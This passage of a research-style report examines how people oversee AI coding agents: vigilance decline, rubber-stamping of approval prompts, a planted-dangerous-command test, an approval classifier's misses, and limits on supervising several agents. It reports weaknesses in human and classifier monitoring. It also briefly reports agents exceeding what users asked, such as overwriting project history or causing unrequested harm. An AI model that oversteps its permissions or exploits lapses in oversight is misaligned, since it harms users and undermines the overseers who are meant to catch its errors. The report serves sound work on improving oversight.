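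Lapses are a third possibility. Someone who stops looking for part of a watch has no hits and no false alarms during that part. Klein and Feltmate point out that this is hard to distinguish from a stricter criterion and lower sensitivity together. Researchers who reanalysed a large data set with a method that estimates lapses separately found that lapses explained an apparent loss of sensitivity. A 2026 study by McCarley and colleagues, which Lupiáñez and colleagues cite, also found changes in bias, lapses and guessing but not in sensitivity. Klein and Feltmate think it would be wrong to conclude that sensitivity never declines, since most of the older evidence comes from different tasks.

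Expectations may explain why the criterion shifts. People often begin an experiment expecting more signals than there are, then respond less as they learn the true rate. Klein and Feltmate describe an analysis of 30 studies that strongly supported this. By the formula given earlier for the best criterion, an overseer who lowers their estimate of the share of bad actions from one in 20 to one in 200 should need evidence about ten times as strong before objecting. Someone who has approved 60 safe commands may be sensibly making a similar adjustment, but it will still make them miss more of the dangerous ones.

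### Why rare errors go unnoticed

A double jump of Mackworth's pointer lasted only a moment, but an approval prompt stays on the screen until someone answers it. Broadbent concluded in 1971 that detections don't decline during a watch when the signal stays visible. If he was right, the vigilance decrement applies more to a scrolling trace than to a prompt. Prompts are more like luggage X-rays or mammograms. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* explains that the person examining those images decides when to move on to the next one.

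People still miss many targets in these tasks when targets are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* summarises an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites evidence that it also affects trained radiologists and airport screeners, and drivers watching for hazards.

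*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people needed much stronger evidence before reporting one (a stricter criterion, g = 1.80). Their ability to tell targets from non-targets (sensitivity) changed little, and that change could have been chance (g = 0.13). The criterion effect is probably overestimated, because smaller studies reported larger shifts, which can be a sign that studies with weak results went unpublished. The researchers could also get usable data for fewer than half of the qualifying comparisons.

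When targets are rare, people may require more evidence before they report one, and they may stop searching sooner. According to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, people who repeatedly press the key for "absent" sometimes develop a bias toward that movement, so they press it before they have finished looking. An overseer who has clicked "approve" 40 times in a row could easily click it again before finishing the review.

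Feedback after every decision made the shift in criterion larger. Caruso and colleagues suggest that when targets are rare, most feedback confirms that there was nothing to find, which strengthens the expectation of finding nothing. Overseers of AI agents get similar feedback whenever a command they approved runs and nothing goes wrong.

Feedback that summarizes performance over a longer period may work differently. In an 18-minute vigilance experiment, *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement* reports that people who received periodic feedback maintained their hit rate, lost less sensitivity and shifted their criterion less than people who received none. Summaries might help because they draw attention to misses, whereas feedback on each decision mostly confirms that nothing was there. Caruso and colleagues couldn't test this properly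 because all their data on summaries came from one publication.

Some obvious remedies have failed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including adding a second searcher and forcing people to respond more slowly. The only one that worked, inserting short bursts of frequent targets with feedback, also increased false alarms.

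A recent experiment suggests that boredom also contributes to the low-prevalence effect. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people look for a T among Ls in 1,420 displays. The T appeared in 10% of displays for some participants and 50% for others. After a quarter of the displays, the program asked participants whether they had been thinking about the search or something else. People missed more targets when their minds had wandered, and once the researchers accounted for this, the target's rarity added little to their predictions of misses.

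The paper's title makes a stronger claim than its conclusion, which is that rarity probably also has some direct effect. Several statistical models fitted almost equally well, and the researchers measured mind-wandering but did not manipulate it. It is also puzzling that participants with rare targets reported more mind-wandering on displays that contained a T, but not clearly more on displays without one, although they could not know in advance which kind was coming. Dewis and colleagues suspect that they underestimated the role of mind-wandering, because asking about it so often may have brought people's attention back to the search.

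### The planted commands

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) describes a test of how people answer an agent's approval prompts. A research vendor paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran, whether or not the tester approved it.

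The testers rejected 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The classifier in Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic's head-to-head figures imply this breakdown:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

If the testers and the classifier had both checked every command, they would have stopped 943, only six more than the classifier alone. Testers rejected 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, so they were least useful where a second check mattered most. They might have done better if they had known that a classifier had already removed the obvious cases.

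Anthropic sells the product and wants customers to use Auto mode, so an outside replication would be useful. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, and a command that deletes a database is less alarming when the database belongs to a study. A developer at work might have been more careful. But the testers knew someone was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful than usual.

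Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands planted early in a session and about 5% of those planted after 50 or more prompts. This suggests that attention declined, but each tester saw only one planted command, so the two rates come from different people. Only testers with long sessions could see a late command, and they may have worked faster, had different tasks or approved more readily from the start. The classifier's rate did not change with session length, which makes it less likely that the late commands were harder to recognise.

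### What the fall from 17% to 5% could mean

Even if the decline did happen within each person, the hit rates alone can't identify its cause. That requires knowing how often testers rejected safe prompts, which Anthropic doesn't report. The following calculation is only an illustration. It assumes that testers rejected 3% of safe prompts early in a session, which is the share of all prompts that Claude Code users reject in real use. With 17% hits, early sensitivity (d′) would be about 0.93 and the criterion (c) about 1.42. The late hit rate of 5% would then fit any of these explanations:

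| What changed | Safe prompts rejected late | Late d′ | Late c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testers became more reluctant to object | 0.5% | 0.93 | 2.11 |
| Testers approved more prompts without reading them | 0.9% | 0.73 | 2.01 |
| Testers got worse at telling dangerous commands from safe ones | 3% | 0.24 | 1.76 |

If the rejection of safe prompts fell to 0.5%, a stricter criterion would explain the whole decline. The second row shows what would happen if testers judged the prompts they read as well as before, but read only about 30% as many as they had early on. Hits and false alarms would then fall by the same proportion, and part of that fall would show up in d′ as lost sensitivity, as Klein and Feltmate warned.

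The first two rows differ by 0.4 percentage points, so distinguishing them reliably would take roughly 3,000 safe prompts from late in the sessions. The distinction matters because clearer wording might help people who can no longer tell the commands apart, but it would do nothing for people who have stopped reading.

The cause isn't clear from the figures from real use either. Anthropic takes the 97% approval rate as a sign that many users approve prompts by reflex, but acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. If one command in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99.9% of commands. Users' settings are better evidence that they find the prompts a burden. About half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule letting some shell commands run without approval, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission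 checks off.

### The shortcuts developers take

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025. Most never made a point of watching the agent's reasoning as it worked. Because there was more to review than they could read, they gave agents small tasks that finished quickly, so they could wait and check the result.

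When the developers reviewed the result, they relied on shortcuts. Many treated the agent's plan as an accurate account of what it had done. "I just look at the plan," one said. They also took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, and skimmed the code, the agent's explanations and its summaries for anything odd. They tended to trust the agent when the work was unfamiliar, such as when it involved a library they had never used. One developer gave the same prompt to two agents and felt more confident when the answers agreed.

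The refund bug would get past all four, because neither the plan nor the tests reveal it. Someone skimming is unlikely to notice one plus sign, and a developer new to billing software might assume the agent knew the convention.

Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations to the volume of work. Part of that work is repeated, because an agent asked to fix one problem may also change other parts of the code, and the developer then has to review everything again. Most of the code in the second review was fine the first time, so new errors are rare. One of the 17 nevertheless read and approved every line, because colleagues working on other parts of the system relied on that developer to know exactly how the code worked.

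Twelve of the 17 interviewees worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, and all 17 used agents regularly, so the interviews can't show how common each shortcut is. The interviews also took place more than a year ago. Agents can now handle much longer tasks, which makes live monitoring harder to skip and leaves more to check at the end.

### Reviewing plans instead of steps

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents for approval, compared with 3% of single prompts. Anthropic treats this as a sign that people scrutinise plans more. That may well be true, but users often reject a plan as part of working it out. A developer may send back a safe plan because they would rather use a different library. To show that people catch more errors in plans, a study would have to plant errors in them.

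There are still good reasons to expect developers to pay better attention to a plan. Objections are common, so they aren't looking for a rare problem. They also review the plan before the agent starts, when they haven't yet approved a long run of safe commands. And judging a plan depends on what they want, which they know better than anyone, whereas judging a shell command may require technical knowledge they lack.

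However, reviewing a plan can't catch errors the agent makes while carrying it out. For the refund function, it would catch a misunderstanding about which customers should get refunds, but not the wrong sign. One developer interviewed complained that the agent sometimes follows instructions and sometimes goes off "on a tangent". Approving the plan can even make such errors easier to miss if the developer then treats the code as already reviewed, as several interviewees did.

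### Leaving approvals to a classifier

Auto mode removes most of the prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an earlier engineering account, reports that the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions by the company's employees. That is lower than the 3% of prompts that users reject, so the classifier isn't catching more danger simply by blocking everything. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from under 10% to about 30%.

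In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed change hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Users who remember what they meant have an advantage in judging whether they consented, provided they read the approval prompt.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they can't sway it towards a bad decision. When the engineers included explanations and the results of the agent's actions, the classifier did worse on their test of overeager behaviour. They think a shorter record is easier to read and gives the agent's framing less influence. People may respond differently from a classifier, but the result is a reason to test whether human reviewers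 also judge risky commands better without the agent's commentary.

In the system that the engineering account describes, the agent can edit files inside the project without a classifier check, because the developer can review and undo those edits later. The refund bug is one of these edits. Auto mode might stop the agent from deleting the billing database, but it would let the wrong sign through, and a developer who no longer sees prompts may feel less need to read the diff. This is the automation complacency described earlier, with the added problem that the classifier never checks for this kind of error.

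Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with Auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and probably used the two modes for different work. The safety systems may also have flagged more harmless sessions in Auto mode, which would lower its percentage even if it caused just as much harm.

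A classifier could make human review more effective by passing on only the doubtful cases. Suppose one action in 1,000 is dangerous and the classifier flags 83% of dangerous actions and 0.4% of safe ones, as in the engineering account. About one flagged action in six would then be dangerous, so reviewers would no longer be looking for something very rare. At present, Auto mode mostly doesn't do this. When its classifier blocks an action, Claude usually looks for a safer route or asks the user, and manual approval returns only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

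Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that customers depend on. Its testers approved 86% of dangerous commands, but the conditions for reviewing production changes can be very different. A reviewer who sees two changes a day, knows the system and would have to repair any damage has much more reason to read each one. Hemmerich and colleagues cite a study in which people inspected mammograms, a task where errors have serious consequences, and their sensitivity did not decline over time. The advice is less likely to work if a team sends every production command to the same person, who would soon be approving another long run of safe prompts.

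## Switching among several agents

Developers often start a second agent because the first one keeps them waiting. Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) found this in *ParallelPilot* when they interviewed 14 people at their own research organisation who regularly ran several coding agents at once. Eight typically ran three sessions, and all 14 said that keeping track of their sessions took real effort.

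An overseer of one agent divides attention between the output and the dashboard. Overseeing three agents also requires dropping one piece of work, picking up another, and remembering to return to the first.

### Leaving a review and returning to it

Suppose one agent is writing the refund function, another is changing the login page and a third is speeding up a database query. The developer is halfway through the refund diff when the login agent asks a question. After taking a minute to answer, the developer returns to the diff and has to recall what the function should do, which lines they had checked and what they were about to check next. Psychologists call the time this takes the resumption lag. *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (Pu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the main drawback of leaving a task in the standard account of interruptions.

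Laboratory experiments show a small version of the same effect. People usually do worse on a task just after doing a different one than when they repeat it. *Dissociating Task Selection and Response Selection in Dual-Task Contexts* gives two explanations, either that people have to prepare again for the new task's rules or that the previous task still interferes. Both could happen to a developer who comes back to billing code still thinking about passwords. The effect can also outlast the switch. *Multitasking*, an article on simulated driving, describes studies in which extra tasks affected people's braking for up to 11.5 seconds.

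Someone who resumes in the wrong place may skip lines they haven't read. If one of those lines contains the plus sign, the developer can't tell, because a diff looks the same whether or not anyone has read it. People also forget to return to a task. Wickens, Gutzwiller and Santamaria (2015), in *Discrete task switching in overload*, cite an air traffic controller who was busy with other traffic and forgot to move a waiting aircraft off an active runway. One of the developers Long and colleagues interviewed would concentrate on one window and then couldn't remember, or even find, what they had told the agent in another. Neither Long nor Pu counted the errors people missed after an interruption, so their studies don't show how often interruptions let a bug through.

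Leaving an agent also differs from leaving a document, because the agent may finish, stall or ask a question at any moment. Pu and colleagues observed 16 people who used agents to make short videos or small web applications and could do whatever they normally did while waiting. With the ordinary interface, the median wait was 76 seconds. People left the agent's tab in 26 of 56 waits and spent 35% of the waiting time away from it. Six of the 16 described a second interruption, when they had to break off the side task to check on the agent.

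Staying on the page was not much better. In earlier interviews by Pu and colleagues, 10 of 12 people said they often watched the agent to catch mistakes, but most found the trace hard to follow, and one reported missing the end of a run "all the time" despite watching for it. The researchers then gave people a side chat, Sidecar, that listed the agent's decisions and let them work on ideas while they waited. Time away from the tab fell to 13% and people felt less scattered, but their median rating of mental demand doubled from 2.5 to 5 out of 7. Many also said they paid more attention to the side chat than to the code.

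### Which agent gets attention next

SEEV, the model of gaze described earlier, predicts which panel a person will look at. Wickens, Gutzwiller and Santamaria adapted it to predict which task an overloaded person will do when they can do only one at a time. Their strategic task overload management (STOM) model draws on 31 experiments. In the model, the current task competes with the waiting tasks at each decision.

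People tend to stay on their current task. Across 25 estimates from 15 studies, they stayed about 60% of the time (95% interval 58% to 62%), although many of the studies had told participants to do two tasks equally often and in random order, which would have meant switching half the time. Four properties of a waiting task make a switch more or less likely.

| Property | People tend to switch to a task that is | Evidence |
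|---|---|---|
| Difficulty | easier | 11 experiments, in which people chose the easier task 63% of the time |
| Priority | more important | Three studies, with mixed or small effects |
| Interest | more engaging | One direct study, of people choosing between search databases |
| Salience | harder to overlook | Indirect, including a 28% advantage for tasks with a visible reminder |

Only the reluctance to switch and the preference for easy tasks had enough data for the researchers to estimate their size. Those estimates don't carry over to code review, so the direction of each effect is more useful there than its size. Most of the data came from choices made within about a second, and in the model a person can reconsider every 0.7 seconds. Someone who switched at 40% of those opportunities would spend less than two seconds on each task, which might be enough to check a gauge but is too short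 to review a diff.

*Time Sharing Between Robotics and Process Control* (Wickens, Gutzwiller and colleagues, 2016) tested the model with people who ran a simulated robotic arm and an environmental control system at once, while a head tracker recorded which one they attended to. The model accounted for over 95% of the variance in how they divided their time across eight conditions. Eight averages are few for testing a model with four task properties. Participants also rated those properties themselves, so a designer couldn't make the same prediction without asking overseers to rate each task.

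Two other results from that study matter more for oversight. People were reluctant to start difficult tasks but found them hard to leave once they had started. Task priority made no difference to how people divided their attention. *Discrete task switching* had already described an experiment in which people favored an easy, conspicuous task over one they rated as more interesting and more important. *Effects of Task Priority and Difficulty in Multitasking Across Screens* (July 2026) examines the question in supervisory tasks on separate displays, which is closer to the situation of a developer with three terminals. It studies priority and difficulty together, and so addresses whether importance counts for more when the important task is also easy.

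In the example, the refund diff is important and long but has no alert, while the login agent's question is short and comes with a blinking card. STOM predicts that the developer will answer the question. If the developer is absorbed in the database query, STOM predicts that they will stay with it and leave the refund diff unreviewed. Telling overseers which agent matters most may not change either outcome.

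### How many agents one person can supervise

Robotics researchers estimate the number of machines one person can keep working, which they call fan-out, from two times. Neglect time (NT) is how long a robot can go without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time (IT) is how long the person needs to get it going again. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, derive fan-out from the share of a person's time that one robot takes up:

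share = IT ÷ (NT + IT)

Fan-out is the number of such shares that fit into the person's whole time:

FO = (NT + IT) ÷ IT = NT ÷ IT + 1

If an agent works alone for 12 minutes and then needs 3 minutes of attention, it takes up a fifth of the overseer's time, and fan-out is 12 ÷ 3 + 1 = 5. The "plus one" is the agent the overseer is dealing with while the other four work. By the time the overseer has spent 3 minutes on each of those four, 12 minutes have passed and the first agent needs attention again.

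If the overseer needs 2 minutes at each visit to remember what the agent was doing, interaction time rises to 5 minutes and fan-out falls to 12 ÷ 5 + 1 = 3.4. The overseer can keep three agents busy, but a fourth would spend part of its time waiting. If remembering took 3 minutes, fan-out would be 3. Olsen and Goodrich also point out that interaction effort grows with the number of robots, because the person has more to keep in memory.

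Many current systems have short neglect times. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed agent systems, 68% of which ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened.

### When two agents need help at once

A fan-out of 5 is achievable only if the agents need attention at different times. In practice, two may stop at the same moment, and one has to wait. Later, all five may be working and the overseer has nothing to do, but that spare time can't make up for the earlier wait.

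The table below shows the effect for agents that work for 12 minutes on average. It assumes that run and visit lengths vary randomly around their averages (following exponential distributions) and that the overseer deals with one agent at a time.

| Agents | Overseer busy, 3-minute visits | Average wait before each visit | Overseer busy, 5-minute visits | Average wait before each visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
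| 2 | 38% | 0.6 min | 54% | 1.5 min |
| 3 | 55% | 1.4 min | 73% | 3.5 min |
| 4 | 69% | 2.4 min | 86% | 6.2 min |
| 5 | 80% | 3.7 min | 94% | 9.7 min |

With five agents and 3-minute visits, the overseer is idle a fifth of the time, yet each agent still waits longer for attention than the visit takes. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies in which operators performed significantly worse when they were busy more than 70% of the time. By that threshold, the overseer should have at most four agents if visits take 3 minutes. If visits take 5 minutes, two agents are comfortable and three are slightly too many.

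These waits assume that the overseer knows at once when an agent needs help. Cummings and Mitchell added the time it takes to notice. Their version of the formula is

FO = NT ÷ (IT + WT) + 1

where WT is the time a vehicle spends waiting, either in the queue or because the operator hasn't realised that it needs anything. They tested the idea in a simulation where one person supervised four drones on a mission to destroy air defences. The drones flew planned routes by themselves, and the operator changed the plans when something unexpected happened and approved critical actions such as firing. Once the researchers included waiting time, their estimates of how many drones a person could handle fell by up to 67%. Failing to notice was the main cause. Automating more of the work shortened the queues, but the estimate still fell by 36% in a highly automated version, because operators were still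 slow to realise that a drone needed them.

The developers whom Long and colleagues interviewed missed requests for clarification and errors more often than any other events, even though both required an immediate response. One described coming back to a session and finding it "stuck there".

### What fan-out leaves out

The formula does not account for whether the overseer's decisions are right. Approving every diff after 30 seconds raises the fan-out to 12 ÷ 0.5 + 1 = 25, even though the refund bug gets through. A slower agent also has a higher fan-out, since it takes longer to need help.

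Neglect time is also hard to define when errors are silent. Olsen and Goodrich give the example of a robot that heads quickly towards its target and into a dead end. Judged by its current speed, it is doing well, but it will have to come back. They found that people often saw such problems and stepped in before the robot detected anything wrong, so measured neglect time depended partly on how much the person trusted the robot. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood base their equation on activity time, which is how long the robot keeps acting effectively before it needs a new command. But an agent can stay active long after it needed attention, as when the agent that wrongly adds refunds to the bill goes on to write the tests, the documentation and the next function.

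*A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams* (2025) attributes some of the older models' overoptimism to an ambiguity in neglect time, which depends on both what the robot can do and how the person behaves. If a team measured how long its developers left their agents alone, the result would reflect both the agents' abilities and the developers' behavior, and the team couldn't separate the two.

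For code, interaction time should include reading. Long and colleagues cite estimates that coding agents produce 140 to 200 lines of meaningful code a minute, while a focused person reads 20 to 40. A minute of an agent's writing therefore takes 3.5 to 10 minutes to read, which puts fan-out between 1.1 and 1.3. Fan-out is higher in most real work because agents also spend time running tests and searching files. But someone who wants to run three agents and read every line needs each agent to average no more than 10 to 20 new lines a minute.

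Longer runs don't necessarily let one person oversee more agents. If an agent works for two hours instead of 12 minutes and produces ten times as much to read, neglect time and interaction time rise together and fan-out stays the same. Fan-out rises only if the overseer can check the work without reading all of it.

An overseer also can't infer from an agent's accuracy how much checking it needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without help differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach a reliability target of 76%, one required 39.2% human review and the other 29.6%. Two agents with similar benchmark scores could therefore take up quite different amounts of an overseer's time.

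### An experiment with parallel coding agents

Long and colleagues built ParallelPilot to make several agents easier to supervise. One part identifies which tasks depend on each other and which would change the same files, then proposes an order for the tasks. Another keeps a log and short summaries of each session. A dashboard shows one card per task, and the card blinks when an agent has a question.

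Sixteen developers from the researchers' company tested ParallelPilot in August 2026. Each worked on two small applications, one with ParallelPilot and one with only GitHub Copilot. The order and the pairing of tool with application varied between people. Each application came with six tickets (short descriptions of a change to make) and a 20-minute limit. Fifteen of the 16 considered themselves beginners or only somewhat experienced at running agents in parallel.

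| Measure | Copilot alone | With ParallelPilot | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tickets completed, of 6 | 4.19 | 5.69 | Recordings and code |
| Tickets completed per minute | 0.27 | 0.45 | Recordings and code |
| Most agents in use at once | 2.31 | 3.25 | Logs |
| Agents they would be comfortable supervising | 2.56 | 4.00 | Self-report |
| Noticed when agents finished or needed help (1–7) | 3.63 | 6.19 | Self-report |
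| Mental effort of tracking agents (1–7) | 4.63 | 2.75 | Self-report |
| Felt in control (1–7) | 3.94 | 4.31 | Self-report |
| Interventions redirected the agent (1–7) | 3.94 | 4.13 | Self-report |
| Trusted the output (1–7) | 4.50 | 4.69 | Self-report |

The first six differences were statistically reliable and the last three were not. The increase in speed is probably real and may be an underestimate, because 14 of the 16 people finished all six tickets with ParallelPilot and couldn't have scored higher. Six of the eight people who used it first also said they applied what they had learned from it when they later worked without it. But the experiment tested planning, logging and the dashboard together, so the gain may come more from doing the work in a sensible order than from better monitoring. The finding that people noticed more also rests on their own ratings, which a blinking dashboard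 would naturally raise.

Developers did not have to review the code. The researchers checked only that each reported ticket matched a change the agents had made, not whether the change was correct, so a developer could have received credit for accepting a refund function with the wrong sign. When asked which setup made output easier to verify, nine participants saw no difference, four chose ParallelPilot and three chose Copilot alone.

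Some of their comments suggest that saving the overseer effort may have a drawback. Two participants said that normally, working out where each session stood reinforced their memory of what the agent was doing. With the summaries, people did this less. One described "giving up my internal representation", and another felt "a tendency to just keep going forward" and asked fewer follow-up questions. The fan-out formula counts the 2 minutes spent rebuilding context only as lost time. If the overseer also thinks about the work during those minutes, removing them raises fan-out but may lower the chance of catching an error. ParallelPilot's experiment can't test this because it included no planted errors.

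### The "AI brain fry" survey

In March 2026, many news outlets reported that overseeing AI was exhausting workers. Their source was *When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"* (Bedard, Kropp and colleagues, 2026), a *Harvard Business Review* article based on a Boston Consulting Group survey of 1,488 US workers at large companies, all of them full-time according to Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026). The survey asked whether "excessive use of, interaction with, and/or oversight of AI tools" had ever tired them mentally by demanding more than their minds could handle. Among those who used AI, 14% said yes.

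That percentage doesn't measure how many people find oversight tiring, because the question combines oversight with use and interaction. Someone worn out by rewriting prompts all afternoon would answer yes. Because the question includes the word "ever", a single bad day is also enough for a yes. Respondents also had to identify the cause of their fatigue, which they may not know.

The survey's comparison of people by how much oversight their work required is more relevant. *'AI brain fry' is real* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that high oversight went with 14% more mental effort, 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload. Its example of high oversight is reading and interpreting text written by a language model, as opposed to letting an agent complete administrative tasks. Reading such text is close to reviewing a diff. But the survey didn't assign anyone to more or less oversight,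 and people whose work needs careful checking may have more demanding jobs in other ways.

Workers who used up to three AI tools reported higher productivity, while those who used four or more reported much lower productivity. These figures don't establish a fan-out of three agents, because someone can use five tools one after another or run eight agents in a single tool. The rates by occupation don't clearly link brain fry to agents either. ITPro reports that it was more common in marketing (26%) than in software engineering (18%), though engineers might be expected to run the most agents.

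Self-report is good evidence of how tired people feel. Employers have reason to care about that even apart from errors, since 34% of respondents with brain fry intended to leave their company, compared with 25% of the others. Self-report is poor evidence of missed errors, because people can report only the mistakes they notice. Some respondents said they were making more small mistakes, but an overseer who approves the refund bug and never finds out can't report it.

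### How far the drone experiments apply

The drone experiments measured how well people monitored, which the survey and the ParallelPilot study did not. In the study of student pilots described earlier, for example, the researchers could count the targets that pilots missed. Two findings should carry over to agents: requests for help pile up whenever they arrive irregularly, and people who are busy with one machine are slow to notice that another needs attention.

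The numbers are less likely to apply to code review. In Cummings and Mitchell's simulation, a drone's icon changed colour with its current action and the map showed its location, so a returning operator could see much of what they needed. A half-finished code review leaves almost nothing on the screen to show what the developer had checked or why a line looked suspicious, so the developer has to rely mostly on memory. Rebuilding context therefore probably takes longer for code than for drones, though none of these studies timed both.

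Drones in the simulation were also identical and independent, so attending to one did not change what the others needed. But coding agents often work on the same files. Fourteen of the 16 developers in the ParallelPilot study had previously run into overlapping or conflicting edits, and one interviewee found that sorting them out took longer than doing the tasks in sequence would have. An overseer who approves a change to the refund function may have to recheck the invoice page that another agent finished ten minutes earlier.

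The largest difference between drones and AI agents is in what counts as needing help. The simulation can detect that a drone has lost a sensor or is running late for its target, and a better alert can bring the operator to the problem sooner. An agent that has finished a diff reports the same thing whether the diff is right or wrong. Cummings and Mitchell cite simulations in which one person controlled as many as 12 aircraft, but those operators didn't have to read written work to decide whether each aircraft had done its job.

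## Measuring workload and detecting inattention

A manager who suspects that a dashboard is overloading the people who oversee AI agents can ask them how hard they are working, time their responses to an extra signal, record eye and heart measurements, or plant errors and count how many they miss. These methods often give conflicting results. Most of them measure workload, and a person with a light workload can still miss an error.

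### Spare capacity and the red line

Mental workload is the demand that tasks place on a person's limited mental resources. Wickens distinguishes a lower range of demand, in which the person has capacity to spare, from an upper range, in which the tasks need more capacity than the person has and performance falls. The boundary between the two is the "red line" mentioned earlier.

The choice of instrument depends on whether the overseer has spare capacity. Overseers who do may catch just as many errors with one dashboard as with another, even if one leaves them much less capacity to handle a question from a second agent. Counting missed errors can't reveal that difference. Extra signals might, because researchers design them to measure spare capacity. Questionnaires might too, and they apply whether or not the overseer has capacity to spare.

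Psychologists have no single scale of workload on which to mark a "red line", such as a questionnaire score that nobody should exceed, although managers would like one. An overseer can have too much to watch while having nothing to listen to. Hart (2006), in *NASA-Task Load Index (NASA-TLX); 20 Years Later*, reviewed 550 studies that used or discussed the NASA-TLX, the best-known workload questionnaire, which she had helped to develop. She concluded that a red line valid across different tasks was still a long way off, because people rate a task relative to whatever else they have experienced.

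### The NASA-TLX

That questionnaire, the NASA Task Load Index, began as a way to study pilots. In *Development of NASA-TLX (Task Load Index)*, Hart and Staveland used ratings of ten workload-related factors from 16 experiments to arrive at six scales. After a task, the person rates its mental demand, physical demand and time pressure, then their own performance, effort and frustration. Each scale runs from 0 to 100 in steps of 5.

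In the original procedure, the person also compares the scales in pairs and chooses the one in each pair that matters more to workload. Six scales make 15 pairs. The number of times the person chooses a scale becomes its weight, from 0 to 5, and the overall score is the weighted average:

W = Σ w(i) × r(i) ÷ 15

Here r(i) is the rating on scale i and w(i) is its weight. An overseer might give these ratings after an hour of reviewing diffs:

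| Scale | Rating | Weight | Rating × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 80 | 5 | 400 |
| Time pressure | 70 | 4 | 280 |
| Effort | 70 | 3 | 210 |
| Performance (0 is good, 100 is poor) | 30 | 2 | 60 |
| Frustration | 40 | 1 | 40 |
| Physical demand | 10 | 0 | 0 |

The weighted score is 990 ÷ 15 = 66. Many researchers skip the comparisons and use the plain average, known as the raw TLX, which is 50 for the same answers. Among 29 studies that compared the two versions, Hart found that the raw score was more sensitive in some, less sensitive in some, and equally sensitive in others. Either version will do, but teams using different versions may report scores of 66 and 50 for the same experience.

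Published papers often don't state which version of the NASA-TLX they used. *Should we use the NASA-TLX in HCI?* (Babaei, Dingler and colleagues, 2025) examined 75 papers from the main conference on human–computer interaction. Two reported weighting and 14 reported using the raw version, but most gave too little detail to tell. Others used only some of the scales or changed the number of points on them.

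The score is hard to interpret even when researchers calculate it correctly. In two experiments that Babaei and colleagues cite, people who only waited still scored 12 and 15. The ratings also don't rise in even steps, so the increase in workload from 30 to 40 may differ from the increase from 40 to 50. *The Mathematical Meaninglessness of the NASA Task Load Index* criticises the combined score on similar grounds.

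The performance scale is a problem in oversight because an overseer who missed the refund bug and is pleased with the review will rate their performance as good, which lowers their workload score. The people a manager most needs to identify may therefore appear slightly less loaded than colleagues who noticed that something was wrong.

Babaei and colleagues also tested whether TLX scores rise when a task is harder. They had 98 people type sentences with a single key while the computer highlighted groups of letters in turn. Each group stayed lit for one second in the easy version and half a second in the hard one. People with the hard version needed about twice as many steps to enter each character (11.8 instead of 5.6), but their average TLX score was slightly lower (48 instead of 52), a difference that could be due to chance.

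This is weaker evidence against the TLX than it seems. Each step in the hard version took half as long, so according to the published averages, both groups spent a little under six seconds on each character. The groups may have found the two versions about equally demanding. Each person also tried only one speed, so they had nothing to compare it with. A team comparing two dashboards should have the same people use both before they rate either.

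The questionnaire barely disturbs the work because people fill it in afterwards, but one rating has to cover the whole session. If an overseer was bored for 55 minutes and overloaded for five, the score won't show the five minutes when a bug was most likely to get through.

### Why ratings and performance disagree

*What do subjective workload scales really measure?* (Matthews, De Winter and Hancock, 2019) compared TLX workload scores with ten measures of performance, taken from tasks such as watching for rare signals and simulated driving. Each comparison involved at least 100 people. Higher workload scores were associated with worse performance on only four measures. People's ratings of their own performance correlated with their actual performance on seven, but no correlation was stronger than 0.5.

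Workload ratings and performance are likely to disagree sometimes. A person can keep performance steady by trying harder, in which case only the rating rises. An interesting task may raise effort and performance together. On some tasks, trying harder makes no difference to performance. For example, even an overseer with plenty of spare capacity will miss a bug if the diff doesn't contain the information needed to recognise it.

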